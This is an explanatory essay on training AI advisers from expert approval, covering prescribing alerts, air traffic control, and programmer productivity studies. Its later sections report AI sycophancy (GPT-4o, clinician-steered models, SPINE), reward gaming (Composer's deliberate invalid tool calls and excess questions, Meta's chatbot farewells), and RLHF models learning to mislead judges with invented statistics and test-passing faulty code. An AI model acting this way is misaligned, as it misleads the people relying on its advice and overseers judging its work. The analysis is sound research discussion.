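Suppose a controller would normally turn an aircraft 30° to pass behind another, and the most efficient safe turn is 10°. Let $t$ increase linearly from 0 for a 30° turn to 1 for a 10° turn. If $C=1-t^2$ and $E=1-(1-t)^2$, then with $\lambda=0.7$ the controller's own turn scores 0.70 and the most efficient one scores 0.30. A 24° turn has the highest score, 0.79.

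The result depends on the scores being curved. If conformance and efficiency changed linearly between the two turns, the controller's own turn would score highest whenever $\lambda$ was above 0.5, and no compromise would score higher than both turns. The curved scores favour a compromise because they barely penalise a small departure from the controller's habit. An experiment has to establish whether controllers are that tolerant of small departures.

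A point between two safe solutions can be unsafe. If the controller would turn an aircraft 20° right to pass behind another and the efficient solution is to turn it 20° left to pass in front, the halfway point is to fly straight ahead, which leaves the original conflict in place. The system therefore has to check each candidate for safety before scoring it.

Controllers liked the conformal advice best, the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely efficient advice less. This suggests that a system could gain some efficiency without losing much acceptance. The value of that gain depends on how much flying time it saves, which a preference ranking cannot measure.

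Other results from the same research group also favour conformal advice. In Guleria's experiments, controllers chose solutions that matched their own strategies in over 70% of scenarios. The survey also describes an earlier test of two controllers, which suggests that people may differ in how much a match matters to them. One controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted a colleague's approach because it seemed more efficient.

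The researchers asked whether conformance matters only once a controller has developed a settled strategy. The Swedish follow-up to MUFASA fits poorly with this idea, since its experienced controllers accepted nearly all the advice and its trainees accepted 72%. Both samples are too small to answer the question, and the two experiments gave controllers different tasks.

The more recent *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) looks at AI agents more broadly, testing them with a regulated assessment framework. It is useful to judge an agent against a professional standard as well as count acceptances, because a controller may like a solution that an assessor would mark down.

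### Advice that is too persuasive

A system should respect some of the preferences in these experiments. A wider separation usually means a longer detour, but it leaves more room for a pilot who turns late. Controllers can reasonably disagree about how much room is worth the extra distance, and proposing 7 miles to a controller who wants 10 only creates work. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust settings such as separation within a system that otherwise optimises its advice. A controller could then state the preferred distance instead of the system inferring it from dozens of rejections. The system could also reject any setting below a safe minimum.

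Using personal advice to win trust is more questionable. Westin and colleagues propose starting a new system with highly conformal advice and gradually moving to better solutions as controllers come to trust it. This might stop controllers from rejecting a good system in its first few months, before they have seen what it can do. But agreement with the controller's own solution is poor evidence that the software is competent. In MUFASA, the advice that controllers accepted most often came from a "system" that could not solve conflicts. Trust gained this way could carry over to later advice that controllers have more reason to question.

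Westin warns that conformal systems can increase trust regardless of how well they perform. A personal style can also make it harder for a colleague to take over the traffic, because the colleague has to understand what the first controller was doing and why. The 2025 survey warns developers against making advice so "persuasive" that it leads to bad or dangerous decisions, and says research on air traffic control has not widely considered this problem.

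The MUFASA experiments could not measure the risk of controllers accepting a familiar-looking turn without checking it. The researchers told controllers that every proposal would solve the conflict, so skipping the check was safe. With software that sometimes makes mistakes, the same habit could bring two aircraft too close together.

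## Whether experts accept good advice and reject bad advice

When advice is sometimes wrong, there are four possible cases, because an expert can accept or reject either good or bad advice. Good advice here means advice that leads to a better decision than the expert would otherwise make. An accept/reject log records only whether the expert accepted the advice, so it can't distinguish all four cases.

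Suppose three doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 50 of them good.

| Doctor | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Doctors A, B and C each accept 50% of recommendations. But a recommendation that A accepts has a 90% chance of being good, compared with 50% for B and 10% for C.

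If $g$ is the share of advice that is good, and the expert accepts good advice with probability $a_G$ and bad advice with probability $a_B$, then

$$\text{acceptance rate}=g\,a_G+(1-g)\,a_B$$

The log gives the left-hand side, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. More decisions will measure the acceptance rate more precisely, but they can't separate the unknowns. The quantity a system needs is $a_G/a_B$, because

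$$\text{odds that accepted advice is good}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{a_G}{a_B}$$

This ratio is 9 for doctor A, 1 for doctor B and 1/9 for doctor C. When it is 1, an acceptance contains no information about the quality of the advice. To measure the ratio, someone has to judge the advice separately. Much of the research that does this is on prescribing alerts.

### Overridden prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a dose that is too high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of how often prescribers override these warnings. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

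| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Most overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, so a system that learned to show fewer of them would mostly be right. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate varied across studies over almost the full range from 0% to 100%. In two of the studies, prescribers overrode about 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one and 68% in the other. The studies used different criteria, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, a system that learned only from the override rate would have treated the two sets of alerts alike.

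A reviewer's judgment of an override also doesn't show whether the patient was harmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

### Two hospital systems with opposite lessons

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied prescribing software at clinics linked to two teaching hospitals in Boston. The software estimated each patient's kidney function and suggested a lower dose, a longer gap between doses or another drug. Over three years it produced 4,120 alerts, and prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Reviewers examined 289 overrides and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly or was close to the cut-off.

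The reviewed overrides came only from prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts, and two-thirds came from the 25 who overrode most often. This probably didn't distort the result much, since reviewers approved 28% of those 25 prescribers' overrides and 32% of the others'.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, found the reverse in an emergency department in Seoul. Their reviewers judged the alerts as well as the doctors' responses, so the study covers all four cases. Of 382 alerts, they could classify 376:

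| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 | 15 |
| Inappropriate alert | 8 | 340 |

In one study of prescribing software, only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate, because the software applied fixed rules that ignored the individual patient's condition. Doctors overrode 93% of the alerts and were nearly always right to do so. The researchers had picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, so 7.3% is not typical of prescribing software.

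Suppose a system at each site learned from overrides and stopped showing the alerts that prescribers usually rejected. For every 100 overridden alerts it removed in Seoul, prescribers would lose about four useful warnings and be spared 96 useless ones. In Boston, they would lose about 71 useful warnings. Under the 25% acceptance threshold in Cursor's illustrative reward for its completion model, the system would treat both sites the same, because acceptance was 22% in Boston and 7% in Seoul.

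In Boston, having prescribers choose a reason from a list did little to show which overrides were appropriate. Doctors and nurse practitioners chose "patient has tolerated this drug in the past" for 180 of 250 overrides. Reviewers judged 32% of those 180 appropriate, compared with 30% of all 250. Whether the prescription was new was a better clue. Reviewers judged 36% of overrides on renewed prescriptions appropriate, compared with under 5% of those on new ones.

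Giving more weight to better-trained prescribers would not have been enough either. Reviewers judged 33% of the doctors' overrides appropriate, compared with 22% of the nurse practitioners'. Singh and colleagues' method of weighting by capability relies on the more capable group being mostly right, but most of the overrides in both groups were wrong.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many irrelevant warnings tend to start dismissing all of them, including the important ones, which is called alert fatigue. In the Seoul emergency department, about one drug order in ten triggered an alert, and in the reviewed sample about one alert in 14 mattered.

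The Seoul figures show why the habit of overriding alerts is hard to break. Reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7%, but would have missed all 28 useful warnings. The real doctors acted on 13 of them.

By the reviewers' judgments, the doctors distinguished good alerts from bad ones fairly well, accepting 46% of the appropriate alerts and 2% of the inappropriate ones. The ratio $a_G/a_B$ was about 20, so an acceptance was strong evidence that an alert was useful, although the estimate depends on just 21 accepted alerts. The reviewers also often disagreed before discussing a case. Their agreement was 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the responses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

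The hospital's own log counted an alert as accepted if the doctor dropped the order, but doctors often placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log treated 182 alerts as accepted, but the researchers checked the records and reclassified about 155 of them as overrides. Under the log's original labels, 7.7% of accepted alerts and 7.0% of overridden alerts were appropriate. The ratio between these rates is about 1, compared with about 20 after the reclassification, so a system trained on the log would have learned almost nothing about which alerts were useful.

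Despite such problems, predicting which alerts doctors will override is a popular proposal for reducing alert fatigue. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained models on doctors' responses to alerts on 6,453 prescriptions at a hospital in Taiwan. The best model predicted the responses with an AUC of 0.94. They suggest that when the model predicts an override, the software should hide the alert or show it without interrupting the doctor. Each doctor would get a weekly email about the alerts.

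They evaluated the model on how well it predicted responses, not on whether the alerts were correct. The model also uses the doctor's identity as an input, which could be dangerous in a place like the Boston clinics. The 25 heaviest overriders there rejected 95% of their alerts, so a model like this would predict that they would reject nearly every alert and hide those alerts from them. Yet reviewers approved only 28% of those prescribers' overrides. The weekly email would help a little, but it could arrive days after the patient had started the drug.

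### Advisers that sometimes give no advice

If constant advice wears experts down, giving less of it might lead to better answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 455 people recruited online in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Every question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

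One group received advice on every question. The other group saw "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the middle four. This group had read in the instructions that the AI would advise only when its input would be highly valuable. On the last two questions, the advice to both groups always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

The "experts" in the paper were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, and they were not necessarily professionals. They accepted 53% of the final recommendations if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, and 38% if it had not. Everyone else accepted 68% and 73%, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance.

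When a self-rated expert's first answer was wrong, accepting the advice would have corrected it. On these questions, the two groups at first accepted similar shares of the advice, 61% and 57%. After the AI had first withheld advice from one group, that group accepted 67%, while the group that always received advice accepted 41%. Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline, though this analysis covers only 182 answers.

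Self-rated experts' acceptance of the advice fell by 15 percentage points in a session of about fifteen minutes, even though the advice was right every time. A system that learned from their acceptance rate would estimate that its advice had become worse.

The effect on decisions was smaller. On the last two questions, self-rated experts finished with 87% of answers right if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, and 78% if it had not. But their first answers had been 71% and 65% right, so the advice added 16 and 13 points. Other participants did worse when the AI withheld advice (85% right, compared with 90%). Across the whole sample, the results were almost equal, at 86% and 87%.

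Wolczynski and colleagues think that withholding advice helped by reducing mental effort. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point rise in acceptance, which leaves most of the rise unexplained.

The study also shows why a system shouldn't assume confident people are better judges of its advice. On the last two questions, self-rated experts' first answers were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for other people. The experts' average confidence was 69 out of 100, compared with 47 for the others, and they rejected far more good advice.

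All the advice was good, so the experiment covers only two of the four cases, accepting good advice and rejecting good advice. People who accept more good advice after a break may also accept more bad advice, and this design could not detect that.

### Treatment advice with no known right answer

For some decisions, nobody can say which of the four cases applies. Sivaraman and colleagues showed 24 intensive-care clinicians sepsis software that recommended treatments based on what had happened to past patients. No trial had tested whether following its recommendations improved survival. Each clinician made decisions about four patients, one without the software and three with it. The researchers chose moments when the software's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

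Twelve of the clinicians negotiated with the advice, seven ignored it and two always accepted some of it. Clinicians who saw the advice chose exactly the recommended treatment about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had not seen it. A log that counted every match as an acceptance would therefore show a 42% acceptance rate, although the advice may have changed only about 9% of decisions. Only 24 decisions were made without the software, so that difference could be due to chance.

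Clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when the software showed which measurements had influenced it, but they did not follow it noticeably more often. A system trained on their ratings would therefore have learned to value the explanation more than a system trained on their decisions would.

Some of the objections were clearly reasonable. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient first, for example with ultrasound to judge whether more fluid would help, and the software had no data from such examinations. Its doses could also look odd, such as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

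Other objections are harder to assess. Eight clinicians expected the software to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and then drugs to raise blood pressure. Some evidence suggests that giving the drugs earlier could help, so the clinicians may have been protecting patients from a bad recommendation or denying them a better treatment.

### Programmers' impressions and measured speed

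Programming should be easier to study because researchers can time tasks. Ziegler and colleagues' 2022 study found that GitHub Copilot users who accepted more suggestions felt more productive, but it did not establish whether they got more done. AI coding tools have also changed a lot since then.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested programmers' impressions directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. Listing the tasks first matters because AI can otherwise raise apparent output, for example by making code longer or splitting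 one job into several. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut task time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

These experts were judging their own work, and they thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. They could check whether the code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

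Acceptance rates may be useful despite the trial's results. Ziegler and colleagues compared programmers with one another, while the trial measured the average error in developers' estimates of the benefit. If everybody overestimates the benefit by about the same amount, those who accept the most suggestions could still benefit most.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

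| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the newer estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

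Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their AI use between February and April 2026. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of added value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

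The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to the next, but because everyone used AI, the experiment doesn't show how either model compares with working unaided. AI very probably saves many programmers time by now, but METR has no reliable figure to compare with programmers' impressions of how much time they save.

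Writing code is also only part of the work of producing software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose without a matching rise in software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues took longer to check changes, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. The tool's log can therefore count a programmer's acceptance as a success even when the accepted code creates extra work for somebody else.

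### When an expert's approval is good evidence

An expert's approval seems most informative about the quality of advice when the expert gets quick feedback, can see mistakes, and has time to check. This conclusion comes from comparing very different studies, none of which varied the three conditions separately.

Code that will not run meets all three conditions. The programmer finds out within seconds and can delete it, and a system that checks whether accepted code stays in the file will record the correction. A drug dose that is too high for a patient's kidneys may meet none of them. The harm can build up slowly, and meanwhile the patient appears to tolerate the drug. Apparent tolerance was the most common reason for overriding the Boston alerts.

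Quick feedback helps experts judge advice only if it concerns the quality they are judging. METR's developers knew within hours whether a task was finished, so their approval was reasonable evidence that the code worked but poor evidence that AI had saved time.

When these conditions don't hold, a system can still learn from approval if someone checks a sample of the decisions. The 289 overrides reviewed in Boston were enough to estimate the share that were appropriate to within about five percentage points, at least for the prescribers sampled. To estimate $a_G/a_B$, a hospital would also need to review accepted alerts, which the Boston study did not do.

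The system could then weight each answer by the logarithm of the ratio. One acceptance from Doctor A, whose ratio is 9, provides as much evidence as about 20 acceptances from someone who accepts 95% of good advice and 85% of bad advice. The second person's rejections would carry more weight than their acceptances, because they reject bad advice three times as often as good advice.

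## What happens to advice when approval is rewarded

An expert's approval can be poor evidence that advice is good. Rewarding a system for approval creates another problem, because training then changes the advice itself.

Suppose an expert faces 100 cases with two options each and picks the right option in 75. Software then recommends an option. The expert always accepts advice that agrees with their choice and accepts contrary advice 40% of the time. Software that always recommends the right option agrees with the expert in 75 cases and contradicts them in 25. The expert accepts 10 of those 25 recommendations, which brings the total accepted to 85. If the software instead repeats the expert's choice every time, the expert accepts all 100 recommendations.

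| Adviser | Recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 85 | 85 |
| Echo | 100 | 75 |

When an adviser is rewarded for having its recommendations accepted, one that repeats the expert's existing opinion scores higher than a truthful one, even though the expert would do just as well without it. The truthful adviser scores higher if the reward is for correct decisions.

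Truthful advice and advice that echoes the expert differ only in the 25 cases in which the expert is wrong. In each of these, the expert has a 40% chance of accepting truthful advice, and the decision is correct only if they do. The expert always accepts an echo, and the decision is then wrong. If a reward gives weight $w$ to acceptance and $1-w$ to correctness, the average reward is $0.4w+0.4(1-w)=0.4$ for truthful advice and $w$ for an echo. Truthful advice therefore gets the higher reward only if $w$ is below 0.4, which is the chance that this expert accepts a contradiction. For a stubborn expert who accepts 10% of contradictions, $w$ must be below 0.1.

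The adviser can echo the expert only if it can see or predict the expert's choice. If it can't, the right option is accepted 85% of the time and the wrong one 55% (the 25 cases in 100 where the expert also chose it, plus 40% of the other 75), so both rewards favour the truth. A model of the individual expert removes this protection. When it puts the chance that the expert has chosen wrongly above 50%, recommending the wrong option is accepted more often, and those are the cases in which the expert most needs correcting.

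### Yes men

Economists have studied the same problem in employees. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a model in which a boss wants to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design setting. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a better one. Nobody will learn the true value, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages work, because a careful estimate usually lands nearer to the boss's than a careless one. But an employee who can find out what the boss thinks will earn more by working on finding that out than by working on the estimate.

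The result requires two conditions that often hold for AI advisers as well. First, no later outcome shows who was right, as when a doctor rejects a recommended biopsy. Second, the adviser can learn the judge's opinion, as when a doctor types a suspected diagnosis into a chatbot. The model also assumes that employees choose how hard to work. Software makes no such choice, but training pushes it towards whatever earns the reward, so it can learn to agree with the judge without any intention to flatter.

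Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive contracts, because they make its workers less honest. The equivalent for an AI adviser is to leave users' acceptance of its recommendations out of the reward. The developer then loses a plentiful source of training data, just as the firm loses some of its workers' effort.

Even an adviser that cares about the right things can pander. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can reject them all. The two want the same thing, except that the adviser ignores the value of the outside option (the default option in the acceptance model). When that option is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even if both people would gain more from a different one. Similarly, a medical system rewarded for acceptance could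 value patients' health exactly as the doctor does and still recommend the drug the doctor is most likely to accept.

### Echoing the expert

A language model is sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

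Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes the fault worse. To a first approximation, it does so if the answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than those that disagree. In the simplest case, where every echo earns one reward and every contradiction another, training changes the odds of an echo as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\,t\,g}$$

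Here $g$ is the reward for echoing the expert minus the reward for telling the truth, and $t$ is the strength of the training. When the expert in the example is wrong, the adviser earns 1 for echoing and 0.4 for telling the truth, so $g=0.6$. An adviser that starts by echoing 20% of the expert's mistakes will echo 31% of them at $t=1$ and 83% at $t=5$. If the adviser is rewarded for correct decisions instead, $g$ is −0.4, and it echoes 3% of the mistakes at $t=5$.

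Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from growing. In the example, the penalty would be 0.6. But if the system can't tell when the expert is wrong and applies the penalty to every agreement, all advice earns 0.4. The system then has no incentive to echo the expert, but also no incentive to prefer correct advice.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. Most of the company's own tests went well, as did an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on separate groups of users. Some expert testers said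 the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday, April 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

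OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger. This is plausible, but several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show that the ratings were the cause. The A/B test offered little protection because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to what the new reward was raising. In the opening example, the echoing adviser would also have won an A/B test.

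Clinicians' opinions can steer an AI adviser in the same way. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models, running each case 20 times. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps alone, then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

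When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models' own lists included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The clinicians' misleading notes also included harmful next steps. Of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one run, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

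Paying attention to the clinician can also help. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, all 21 versions did better, by an average of 20.4 points, though part of that gain came from copying. In a further test, a clinician argued with the model's chosen diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time and a wrong one 100% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but this resistance is less useful because they corrected a wrong one in just 26% to 28% of cases.

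Lopez and colleagues suspect that training for consumer use made the models prone to agree. Their experiment compared finished models without varying how they were trained, so it can't show whether rewarding approval was the cause.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent models still give in when users keep arguing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who held a false belief and defended it with a new argument each time. A conversation lasted up to 25 turns, and the tested model failed if it stated the user's claim as true. The table covers 100 questions that assume a false fact and 100 that assume a stereotype.

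| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include between 2% and 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score. The five-turn figures are probably closer to ordinary use, since few doctors would argue with their software for 25 turns.

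Tang and colleagues also read models' reasoning where it was visible. In 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question, the reasoning contained the correct position. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply agreed and left the correction out. Giving a model more knowledge would not fix a failure like this.

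Sycophantic advice may do less damage than these figures suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

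People probably benefited from the chatbot because they learned something from it and allowed for its bias. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic than people were used to, the benefit shrank. Users also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, so rewarding approval would not necessarily produce ever more flattery. Replies from 102 other models to the experiment's opening messages showed no trend towards more sycophancy over time. However, the participants were not experts, and people who lean towards an answer are easier to persuade than a surgeon who has already decided.

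Sycophancy also has sources other than approval training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy after they had learned to follow instructions and before any training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it the same or lower in the other five.

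A sycophantic model is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a bad reward. But this doesn't rule out a problem with rewards like the one OpenAI added, because the three models trained on fixed sets of compared answers, while ChatGPT's ratings came from the people whose approval it was being trained to win.

### Staying silent on hard cases

A system that never gives false advice can still raise its acceptance rate by withholding advice that is likely to be rejected. Suppose a truthful adviser is trained on the illustrative reward for Cursor's Tab, which favours silence when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. If the expert accepts only 20% of contradictions, the adviser earns the most reward by staying silent in all 25 cases where the expert is wrong. Its acceptance rate rises from 80% to 100%, but the expert makes five more mistakes. Suppression bias has the same result when many clinicians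 reject a correct but difficult treatment.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned two ways to avoid hard cases while being trained on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues described this training in March 2026. The training loop resembles Tab's, and each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor releases a new version only if tests show that nothing has got much worse. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

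Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not count against it.

Training can teach a model to make broken calls without ever rewarding them. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. Each failure makes an honest attempt less likely next time, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, the broken call becomes more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

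The other trick was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more of them, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

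These two cases are fairly good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, since each behaviour exploited a particular rule and Cursor dealt with it by changing that rule. However, Composer's reward was more complicated than approval. Meta ran a cleaner test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in how much the reward counted "Love" reactions, the heart users can attach to a message. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

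| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and with the largest weight on hearts it sometimes said it repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user said they were having a bad day, and the reply that scored higher for hearts dropped the question about what was on their mind and offered a list of resources.

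Since nothing else differed, the reward for approval must have caused these changes. The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether users were worse off.

Composer asked too many questions and Meta's chatbot asked too few, but each avoided the part of its work that could lower its reward.

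### Persuading without being right

In the opening example, the expert accepts 40% of advice that contradicts their own judgment, whatever the adviser says. Real advice comes with an argument, and training can make that argument more persuasive even if the advice gets no better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other, it wrote a short program. The rewards imitated human judgment. Rewards for answers came from models of people's evaluations. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 experienced student programmers to judge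 the programs, with ten minutes per program.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but the answers were more persuasive, with consistent arguments and invented statistics. The programs were harder to read, and faulty ones now passed all of the tests the judges wrote, even though the judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. In one pair of faulty programs, the version written after training passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier version passed 58%, but only the later version fooled the judge.

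Wen and colleagues also trained a model with true correctness as the reward. It gave more correct outputs, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The training method was the same, so this experiment comes close to showing that the flaw was in the imitation of human judgment.

This result is a problem for learning from experts, because the value of an acceptance as evidence depends on the ratio $a_G/a_B$, the expert's chance of accepting good advice divided by their chance of accepting bad advice. Assuming for illustration that the programmers approved 80% of correct programs throughout, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.7 during training. A company could therefore measure its experts' judgment, find it good enough to learn from, and then make it less reliable by training a model on it.

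The models were small by today's standards, and the judges were checking someone else's work under a time limit. A programmer who has to keep working with the code would probably find more of the faults, but a doctor who gets dozens of recommendations an hour has less than ten minutes for each.

### Changing what the person wants

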